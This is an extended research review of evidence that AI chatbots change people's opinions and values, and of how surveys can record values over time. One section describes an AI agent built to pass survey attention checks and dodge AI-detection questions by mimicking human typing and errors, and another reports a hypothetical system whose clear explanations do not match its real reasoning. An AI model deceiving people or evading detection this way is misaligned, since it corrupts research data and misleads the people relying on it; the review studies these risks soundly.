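People are bad at noticing changes in their own opinions, so researchers have to measure those opinions before and after people use AI. Three claims need separate evidence. There is strong evidence that AI can change an opinion in an experiment, mixed evidence that the change lasts and reaches people's deeper values, and very little evidence that whole populations have already shifted.

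### Opinions in a single conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers measured how much more the other participants' ratings changed than the control group's.

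| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had strong incentives to try hard. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

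The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell which claims were false.

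In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually doesn't. Experiments on writing tools come closer to everyday use because people are focused on writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set to favour one side. The assistant changed both what those participants wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

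*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result from two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale. This is close to the shift AI produced by open argument in Hackenburg's experiments, though the scales are only roughly comparable. According to the same report, people's views shifted even when they rejected the suggested text, and warnings made little difference.

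*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. In the condolence letters example, a user might reject every sentence the assistant suggests and still spend the time thinking about whether the letter is comforting, not whether it is sincere.

People also see AI text they did not ask for. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position. The effect can be very small when the AI has not been told to take a side. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which readers of a Wikipedia text had an average opinion score of 3.47, while readers of an ordinary chatbot's summary averaged 3.57, slightly more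 liberal.

Nearly all these results concern opinions on particular issues. Someone who learns that a tax raises little money may turn against it and still care about the poor as much as before. Since Hackenburg's AI persuaded people with facts, or with claims that looked like facts, many of those people probably changed their opinions without changing their values.

### What remains after weeks or months

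*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's team, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. In September 2026, the team recontacted people from its three newer policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again.

| Persuader | Shift just after the conversation | Shift 5–10 months later |
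|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

The 1.9 points could be as little as 0.4 or as much as 3.3, and the researchers had not published their plan for this follow-up in advance. In the donation experiment, AI had no detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months.

A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people talk to chatbots repeatedly. If someone has ten such conversations about the same policy and the lasting effects add up, her view moves 19 points. If each conversation only renews the effect of the last, her view moves about 2. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know which is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement about AI's long-term influence depends on the answer.

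In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that argued for a more lenient or a stricter view, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven came back about two weeks later.

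| The chatbot argued for | People | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Most persuasion fades, so it is odd that these changes seem to have grown. One possible reason is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where ratings would tend to drift even without persuasion. A very high rating is often partly chance, so a student who gives an act 8 on one day may well give it 7 on another. The drift was perhaps larger after two weeks, once people had forgotten their first answers. It might not have shown up in the control cases, because their average rating was already near the middle and upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but 53 people is a small sample for such a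 surprising result.

Their title also claims more than they measured. A student who becomes more lenient towards the manager may have thought of an excuse for him and may still care about fairness just as much. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offenders had disappeared after two weeks, which suggests that the change did not spread far beyond the question the chatbot had argued about.

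There is better evidence that AI can change a more general trait, intellectual humility, which is the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a reflective conversation led by AI raised intellectual humility moderately, and the gain was just as large 14 days later. If the gain lasts longer than that, AI could strengthen people's capacity to revise their values as well as change the values themselves.

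Trials with daily use have mostly measured well-being and people's relations with AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied the chatbot's behaviour in small steps, from cold and formal to very warm. Users of the warmer versions grew more attached to them, and their beliefs about whether AI could be conscious changed. The conversations did not measurably benefit their mental or social health.

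In the trial's first session, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who asked users for ratings after one short chat would therefore overestimate how much they would like warmth after a month.

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran another four-week trial, with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied the topic of conversation and whether people used text or voice, and neither had an overall effect on well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been lonelier to start with. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not compare use with no use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of a 28-day trial with the same design,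 concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it.

None of these trials shows whether months of ordinary use change what people think is right. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying this, with more than 30,000 turns of conversation from people who discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks. A research proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, argues that nobody has yet run an adequate and long enough field experiment on political attitudes, and outlines a six-month one. Chatbots might moderate people's views by giving them balanced information, or harden those views by agreeing with whatever people say, and existing experiments offer some support for both possibilities.

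### Whole populations

Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. With so many users, even a tiny average effect could matter if it always went in the same direction, but it would be hard to detect. If a tenth of a country's adults each had one conversation like those in Hackenburg's experiments, all arguing for the same side of the same issue, and their views were still shifted by 1.9 points some months later, the national average would have moved by 0.19 points. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

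A chatbot may replace a misleading leaflet or an honest newspaper, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the chatbot's net effect depends on how good its information is compared with what people would otherwise have read. It mentions an experiment in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did.

A study of Reddit comes closer to population data. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments posted in the site's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored each comment by how closely its wording matched liberal or conservative speeches in Congress in 2021. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical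 author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Comments also became less hostile.

What people posted changed, but their beliefs and values may not have. The increase in polarization was concentrated among people who posted rarely, whose comments also showed the most signs of AI writing. Comments probably written with AI help tended to echo the post they were answering. A mildly liberal user who asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a liberal post may therefore publish something stronger than she would have written herself. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines the related problem of AI help changing readers' impressions of what the writer thinks.

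Timing is another weakness, because ChatGPT appeared about three weeks after the US midterm elections of 2022, when political talk was changing anyway. Wang and colleagues ran several tests and think the elections are an unlikely explanation. But they could not know for certain which comments AI had helped to write, and they had no version of Reddit without ChatGPT for comparison.

Opinion polls avoid the problem of AI-written comments but don't isolate AI's effect on people's views. The recent fall in support for same-sex marriage happened while chatbots were spreading, but it was mostly among Republicans, so party politics is at least as plausible a cause. To begin to separate the two, a pollster would need to know how much each person had used AI and what they thought before they used it.

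Researchers can at least predict what a shift caused by AI might look like. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put moral questions from two international surveys to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, in the languages used by the survey respondents. The model's answers were closest to public opinion in Western and other rich democracies. On personal matters such as divorce and abortion, its answers for other countries clustered around those typical of the rich democracies. On bribery and tax fraud, its answers were stricter than public opinion in almost every country.

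If chatbots were pulling the world's values towards their own, later surveys should show opinion on divorce outside the West moving towards the Western range, and people everywhere becoming stricter about tax fraud. Both changes together would suggest that chatbots had an influence, particularly if heavy users' views moved most. A shift on divorce alone would be weak evidence, since films, migration and rising incomes might also cause it.

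### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the feedback problem itself, in which developers train AI on opinions that earlier AI has influenced. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while alternatives dwindle. Their mathematical model has one AI and many users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity:

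1. Each user makes her own imperfect measurement and forms a belief.
2. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and tells everyone the result.
3. Each user treats this as independent evidence, although her own belief is already part of it, and becomes more confident.
4. The AI combines the more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

What happens next depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. This is the size of the echo: one unit of confidence that the AI sends out comes back as this many units. If the product is above 1, the echo grows with every cycle, and an early error becomes permanent. If it is below 1, fresh measurements eventually correct the error.

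With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and after five cycles an early belief counts for about 1,000 times its original weight. Each new measurement still counts only once, so new measurements no longer help, however long the users keep measuring.

The model assumes that users never talk to one another, that they don't allow for the double counting, and that the AI has no evidence of its own. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and independent sources of knowledge would work against lock-in, and that people trust a summary of a huge group less than the formula might imply. The model is also harder to apply to values, because the theorem concerns a quantity with a true answer, and nobody can measure the true acceptability of an AI-written condolence letter. Users could still double count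 by taking the assistant's view as outside confirmation of their own, but nobody could use the model to determine whether the view they settled on was wrong.

Laboratory evidence supports part of this loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own bias increased. However, judging faces is very different from judging right and wrong.

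Qiu and his colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read and summarized all their views. On each topic, the group converged near one extreme. Some convergence was likely from the start because the researchers had told the simulated people to update their views according to how much they trusted the authority. The move to an extreme is more interesting, but it may come from the way these models write rather than from anything people do.

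For evidence from real users, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two random ideas were on the tree. Their main analysis covered only ideas about morality, politics and religion.

| Question | Result on the main measure |
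|---|---|
| Did users' ideas become less diverse over time? | Yes with GPT-4; with GPT-3.5-turbo they became more diverse |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new version replaced an old one? | Yes, at all three dates with enough data |
| Did individual heavy users' ideas become less diverse after new versions? | Probably, but chance could explain it (p = 0.07) |

The downturn at the version dates is the most striking result, because a slow change in users or fashions would not normally produce a sudden downturn. But some other measures of diversity gave weaker or opposite results for one of the three dates. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

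WildChat records what people typed into a chatbot, and nothing in it links the range of users' questions to the range of their values. If users in 2024 asked about fewer moral subjects than users in 2023, their values may not have narrowed. They may have learned what the chatbot was good for and taken their other questions to friends.

### How fast each error could appear

Ecologists usually study forgetting across generations. AI could affect opinions over much shorter periods.

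| Process | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| AI moves an opinion in a conversation | 14 minutes |
| Most of that movement fades | Between one month and ten |
| A developer replaces one version of a model with another | Several months |
| People's sense of normal weather adjusts | 2–8 years |
| A new generation of fisheries scientists takes over | 30 years |

Someone who was 18 when ChatGPT came out is now about 22, and nearly all living adults remember life before it. Papworth and colleagues distinguished four errors, and people who lived through a change can make three of them.

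| Error | When it could affect AI-shaped values | The condolence letters |
|---|---|---|
| Personal amnesia | Now | A man who disapproved in 2021 says he never minded. |
| Change blindness | Now | A woman believes that most people still disapprove, although most now approve. |
| Memory illusion | Now | A man recalls that everyone used to write long letters by hand, although many people signed a shop-bought card. |
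| Generational amnesia | Mostly later | A woman who was five in 2022 turns 18 in 2035 and has never known people to object. |

Personal amnesia is the biggest worry for now. About four years is long enough for people to get used to unusual weather, and the students who changed their minds about busing misremembered their old opinions within days. Another reason to expect it with AI is that most participants in the writing experiments did not notice the assistant's bias, and people who never noticed an influence are unlikely to recall it later.

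Generational amnesia may set in sooner where people leave after a few years. Students who entered a four-year American high school in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, graduated in the summer of 2026. Apart from a few who are repeating a year, no current students attended high school before ChatGPT, so they can't learn from older classmates what used to count as one's own work. Their teachers do remember, and can pass on that experience by explaining how earlier students wrote essays and why it mattered.

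If social media algorithms count as AI too, generational amnesia is already possible among adults, because today's 20-year-olds learned to read after those algorithms came into use.

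## Whether earlier values can be recorded and compared

People can't reliably remember what they used to think, so researchers need answers recorded at the time. Historical ecologists used schooners' logbooks and photographs of trophy fish. For public values, the closest equivalent is a survey that has used the same questions for decades.

### Three long series

The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American opinion and behaviour since 1972. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs it and repeats a core set of questions in every round. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, it keeps the wording of old questions unchanged so that changes in opinion can be measured clearly. In the 2024 round, 3,309 people completed the main survey, a weighted response rate of 44.6%. The 2026 round has its own entry page, NORC's *Welcome to the 2026 General Social Survey!* (2026),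 but funding beyond that round is less certain. The NSF, the US government's science funding agency, expected to spend $14–16 million over four years on the 2026 and 2028 rounds, but its award record, *The General Social Survey, Data Platform, Methodological Innovation, and Dissemination Enhancement*, lists about $8 million and ends in August 2027.

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and covers far more countries. It asks about subjects including religion, gender equality, democracy, trust and well-being. The Policy Institute at King's' *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* reports that it has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with data from its sister project, the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. The eighth wave started in January 2024 and was due to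 finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*, though the two projects scheduled their joint fieldwork in Europe for 2026–2027. The World Values Survey asks each national team to raise the money for its own fieldwork, so which countries take part depends partly on who finds a sponsor. A worldwide average can therefore change because different countries took part.

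The European Social Survey has measured attitudes, beliefs and behaviour about every two years since 2002. Researchers have complete data from 31 countries for Round 11 (2023–24), according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). Fieldwork for Round 12 began in September 2025. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) reports that 31 countries were again expected to take part, with data releases planned for November 2026 and April 2027.

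There is a good record of many general values from before ChatGPT, but a much patchier one of the practices that AI may change. The GSS included questions about internet use in the early 2000s, but its questions on "digital societies", which cover attitudes to technology, were new in 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out. A researcher using those questions as a baseline would be starting late, as the photographer in Key West did.

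### What has to stay the same

Small changes in wording can affect survey answers more than decades of real change in opinion. In experiments on the General Social Survey (GSS) in the 1980s, roughly a quarter of Americans thought the country was spending too little on "welfare", but nearly two-thirds thought so when the interviewer said "assistance to the poor". Keeping the old wording can also distort comparisons. GSS interviewers once asked whether there should be laws against marriages between "Negroes" and whites. If they had kept that word, later answers would partly have measured people's reaction to it.

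Researchers also need to select people the same way each time. In the early 1970s, interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) had some freedom to choose whom they questioned within a block, as long as they filled quotas. When new funding allowed a stricter random sample, NORC used both methods in 1975 and 1976. *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting* illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical case. If the share of "very happy" people rose by 10% between 1974 and 1976, researchers could tell whether Americans had become happier or the new sample had reached happier people.

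The third condition is the mode, meaning whether people answer an interviewer, a web page or a paper form. Someone who dislikes immigrants may hide it from an interviewer but admit it on a form. The European Social Survey used only face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, when nine countries switched to self-completed forms. Response rates to interviews had been falling, and the organisers decided to switch entirely to self-completion from Round 13, in 2027–28. In Round 12, nearly every country interviews a random half of its sample and sends the other half a web or paper questionnaire, so that researchers can estimate how much answers differ between the two modes.

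The figures below, which are invented, show why this matters.

| Round | Face-to-face | Self-completion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% agree | – |
| 12 | 55% agree | 45% agree |
| 13 | – | 42% agree |

Someone who had only the first and last figures would report a fall of 18 points. With the overlap, she can add the 5-point fall among people who spoke to an interviewer to the 3-point fall among people who filled in a form. Opinion fell by about 8 points, and the other 10 came from the switch from interviews to forms.

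The calculation assumes that the two halves differ only in how they answered, but they may also contain different kinds of people. UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) reports that in Britain, 39% of the self-completion sample had responded by the end of January, against 28% of the face-to-face sample. Hanson and colleagues report that in many countries, self-completion overrepresents educated people more than interviews do. The organisers also redesigned the core questionnaire for Round 12. If both halves received the new version, comparing them won't show how the redesign affected answers.

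The GSS changed mode at about the same time. NORC moved it mainly to the web in 2021 because of the pandemic, and since 2022 has combined web, face-to-face and telephone answers. It randomly assigned households to be offered either the web or an interview first, and NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that both orders gave equivalent estimates. This comparison does not isolate the effect of answering on a screen, because households in both groups could end up using either mode. NORC still advises researchers to warn readers that changes since 2021 may come from the method. This is a problem for studying AI, because two of the best records changed their methods in the same few years that chatbots spread.

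### The same question can measure something else

Even with identical wording, sampling and mode, people may come to understand a question differently. Statisticians call the requirement that they don't measurement invariance. In simplified form,

x = τ + λη

where x is the average answer to a question, η the strength of the value behind it, λ how much the answer rises when the value is one point stronger, and τ the answer people would give if the value were at zero. Averages from two years are comparable only if τ and λ are the same in both.

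Suppose a survey asks how important it is, from 0 to 10, that a letter be "sincere". In 2021 the strength of people's concern for sincerity is 6, with λ at 1 and τ at 1, so the average answer is 7. By 2035 they care exactly as much, but many now take a sincere letter to mean one the sender wrote by hand without help, which seems a lot to ask. This lowers τ to −1 and the average answer to 5. The published trend would be a two-point drop in how much people care about sincerity.

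Researchers can detect this by asking several questions about the same value. If people's answers about keeping promises and admitting mistakes stay at 7, and only the answer about letters falls, its meaning has probably changed. But if every τ falls by two points at once, the answers are the same as if the value itself had weakened by two points, and no test on those answers alone can distinguish the two explanations. A technology's effect would therefore be easier to detect if it changed only letters than if it changed how people talk about sincerity in general.

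### When nobody has changed their mind

An average can also move because the population changes. For example, a public might consist of two equally large cohorts, groups of people born around the same time. If 40% of the older cohort and 60% of the younger approve of a practice, average approval is 50%. If the older cohort dies and is replaced by an equally large one with 80% approval, the average rises to 70%, although nobody changed their mind.

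The average can also stay the same while people change their minds. Suppose approval in the surviving cohort fell from 60% to 20% while the newcomers were arriving. The average would still be 50%, and a reader who saw only that figure would think opinion hadn't changed.

Cohort replacement, the process Pauly described among fisheries scientists, is slow. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly 7% of adults are replaced in four years. Even if the newcomers were 40 points more approving than the people they replaced, as in the example, average approval would rise by less than 3 points. A much larger change since ChatGPT's release would have to come mainly from people changing their minds, migration or a change in the survey.

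Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing people born in the same decade across several survey rounds, but questioning the same individuals again is better. The Dutch team described in *World Value Survey* designed its data collection to compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026, which gives two measurements before ChatGPT and one after. Researchers can then identify who changed, but not why, and people who agree to a third interview after 14 years may be unusually settled.

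### Answers that no human gave

All of this assumes that a person answered the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent, a program that reads each page of an online survey, chooses answers and types them in by itself. He gave it an invented age, income, education and home state, and it kept a memory of its earlier answers. It typed one key at a time and made spelling mistakes to match its assigned education. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people, it passed 99.8%. To detect AI, some researchers ask for things that AI can do and most people can't, such as reciting the Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of these requests.

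Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, also calculated how many fake answers it would take to change which candidate was ahead in a poll. For seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 people each on average, the number ranged from 10 to 52. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of that size is 16 people, so adding 17 supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. A trend in values is usually harder to reverse because the differences are larger, but fake answers could easily produce a small annual drift.

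Westwood showed what an AI agent could do in a survey but did not measure how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he did not distinguish people who get help from AI, agents that a person sends a survey link, and agents that operate on a survey company's panel without human involvement, which would also have to build up a believable account history. They add that he withheld his code. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys. A study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online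 survey data?*, Westwood said outsiders can't check the result because Prolific has not given them access to its detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The five that worked checked for unnatural typing, superhuman knowledge, obedience to hidden instructions (two tests) and signs of automation in the browser. Zhang and colleagues then counted everyone who failed at least one of these five.

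| Source of respondents | Failed at least one effective test |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 41.0% |

Some of the respondents who failed were probably people who pasted in text or looked things up. More sophisticated agents may also have escaped detection, but Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely. Only one agent beat the tests, and its designer knew what they were. It took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

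At the end of the survey, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests averaged 2.47, and those who passed averaged 1.04. The average was 2.33 on MTurk, well above the 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed suspect answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This contamination is a particular problem for research on AI-shaped values because it raised approval of AI itself. A company that surveyed the public online about AI-written condolence letters might count AI-generated answers as public opinion.

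The cost of running AI agents is becoming a weaker defence against their use in online surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including three that anyone can download and run at home for the price of the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Their written answers were the best clue, differing from human answers much more than their timing or ratings did. The free agents were the easiest to catch from their writing. However, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than guessing when an agent kept up a whole invented personality. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection.

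The long-running surveys are much safer than a paid online panel. A household can enter the 2026 GSS only with a number that NORC mailed to its address, and Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune to the attack he describes. But a real person with a valid number can still ask a chatbot what to write. In a 2024 online sample, about a third of people said they had used such tools to answer survey questions, and Zulkey (2024) reports that AI-written answers tend to be "suspiciously nice". If nicer answers replace blunt ones, prejudice will seem to decline. Interviewers make it hard to use a chatbot, so the European Social Survey is giving them up just as this protection becomes useful. Keeping a small face-to-face sample in every later round would be a sensible precaution, as it was for Zhang and colleagues.

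### Text from before late 2022

Old writing can extend the record to before the first surveys and to subjects pollsters never asked about. Advice columns, sermons, court judgments and etiquette books record views on how people should behave, such as what a decent person writes to a widow. Text reliably dated to before ChatGPT's release is very unlikely to have come from a chatbot, though a few companies already sold AI writing tools by then.

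Later text mixes human and AI writing. In "Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues studied more than 15 million summaries of biomedical papers. They projected how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, and compared this with its actual frequency. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delves", appeared far more often than projected. The researchers concluded that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the 2024 summaries. Their projection is a counterfactual reference, like dynamic B0, and it works because they have plenty of text from before chatbots to build it from.

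The older text has gaps too. In the 1750s, about 40% of English bridegrooms and more than 60% of brides could not sign the marriage register, so most women left no letters. Families keep the letters they are proud of, and publishers print what they can sell or defend in court. In a collection of scanned library books, a novel that 12 people read counts as much as one that a million read. Newer writing also disappears quickly. The Pew Research Center found in "When Online Content Disappears" (2024) that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Even with good dates and clean text, a researcher may know only what a small, literate and rather self-conscious part of the public wanted others to read.

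### Buckets and engine rooms

Climate scientists have kept the record of sea temperatures usable through worse changes in method than a switch from interviews to web forms. In the nineteenth century, sailors measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. The water usually cooled on deck as some of it evaporated, especially in the canvas buckets that later became common. On many twentieth-century ships, the crew instead measured the temperature of seawater entering the engine room. These readings tended to be slightly too warm. A fleet that switched from buckets to engine intakes would therefore report a warmer sea even if the sea's temperature hadn't changed.

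A change in the mix of ships could have the same effect. In 2008 David Thompson and colleagues attributed a sudden drop of about 0.3°C in the global temperature record in 1945 to such a change rather than to a sudden cooling of the ocean. During the last years of the war, about 80% of the readings came from American ships, which mostly used engine intakes. After the war, about half came from British ships, which mostly used buckets.

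Scientists correct for this in several steps:

1. They find out from logs, instructions to crews and the nationality of each ship how its crew probably took the temperature.
2. They calculate how much heat a bucket of that kind would lose, given the wind, the air temperature and the minutes it stood on deck.
3. They add the lost heat back to the bucket readings and allow for the extra warmth of the intakes.
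4. They compare the result with independent records, such as air temperatures from coasts and islands.

Nobody wrote down how long most of the buckets stood on deck, so in 1995 Chris Folland and David Parker estimated it from the seasons. A bucket loses more heat in winter, when the air is much colder than the water, so uncorrected readings exaggerate the difference between winter and summer. They looked for the time on deck whose correction would remove this exaggeration. For the years just before 1941 the correction came to roughly 0.4°C, which is large compared with the warming they were trying to measure.

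The sailors who noted their methods had no idea that anyone would need the information. Survey researchers can plan for it, and by inference they would need notes like these:

| Note about a sea temperature | Equivalent for a value survey |
|---|---|
| Bucket or engine intake | Interviewer, web page or paper form |
| Type of bucket and minutes on deck | Exact wording, question order and screen layout |
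| Nationality of the ship | How the organisers chose, invited and paid people |
| The original reading, before anyone rounded it | The original written answers, before anyone sorted them into categories |
| Wind and air temperature | Which AI tools people had, and what they understood the question to mean |

NORC already does part of this. For 2024, it has released how long people took on each section and which device and browser they used. It has also published an experiment in which AI models sorted written answers into categories, along with the categories that human coders and the respondents chose. The organisers of the European Social Survey plan to include an AI-generated draft when they translate the Round 13 questionnaire. They should keep that draft too, since a model might, in many languages at once, choose a slightly different word for "duty" than earlier translators did.

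Climate scientists can still test an old measurement method by sewing a canvas bucket, filling it with water and measuring how fast it cools. Survey researchers can't go back and ask the public of 2021 the same question on a different form, so they have to run the old and new methods together while they can still do both.

### Does "honesty" still mean the same thing?

Good records of earlier values may not be enough for comparison if the meanings of the words change. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI systems alter what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean in practice. Once millions of people use AI to write, whether a person wrote a text becomes an ethical question that hardly arose before. He thinks this is a problem for developers who train a system on a fixed description of human values, because using the system changes the world the description was meant for.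 He argues that new data don't solve the problem, since people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

He gives two examples. In the first, developers train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly, but it learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. A clear explanation is then no longer necessarily a faithful one. In the second, an assistant asks for users' "consent" before it acts. Users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused, so although they say yes, they perhaps don't consent in the sense of deciding freely.

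Spizzirri argues for the claim but does not measure how anyone uses these words. He also exaggerates how new the distinctions are. People knew long before AI that a politician can give a clear reason that isn't the real one. For centuries, English judges have dealt with consent that rests on excessive trust. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal considered a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and given her property to its head. The judges accepted that such a gift might not be freely given, although she lost because she had waited too long to ask for it back. So AI may have produced new cases of old concepts rather than new concepts.

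His point still matters for surveys, because a new case can change what people think of when they hear a word. If 80% of the public called honesty "very important" in 2021 and 80% do in 2035, those figures don't show whether people have changed what they count as honest.

Researchers can test for this by asking people to rate characters in short invented stories as well as themselves. Gary King and colleagues developed the method in "Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research" (2004). People in China had rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for about 70 years. Both groups also rated the same invented characters, and measured against those characters, the Mexicans had more say.

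A survey on honesty could ask people to rate Ben, who hides a fault in the car he is selling, and Anna, who sends a widow a letter that an assistant wrote and signs it as her own. If Ben's average score for honesty stayed at 1 out of 10 from 2021 to 2035 while Anna's rose from 2 to 7, the public would still condemn lying but would now see letters like Anna's as more honest.

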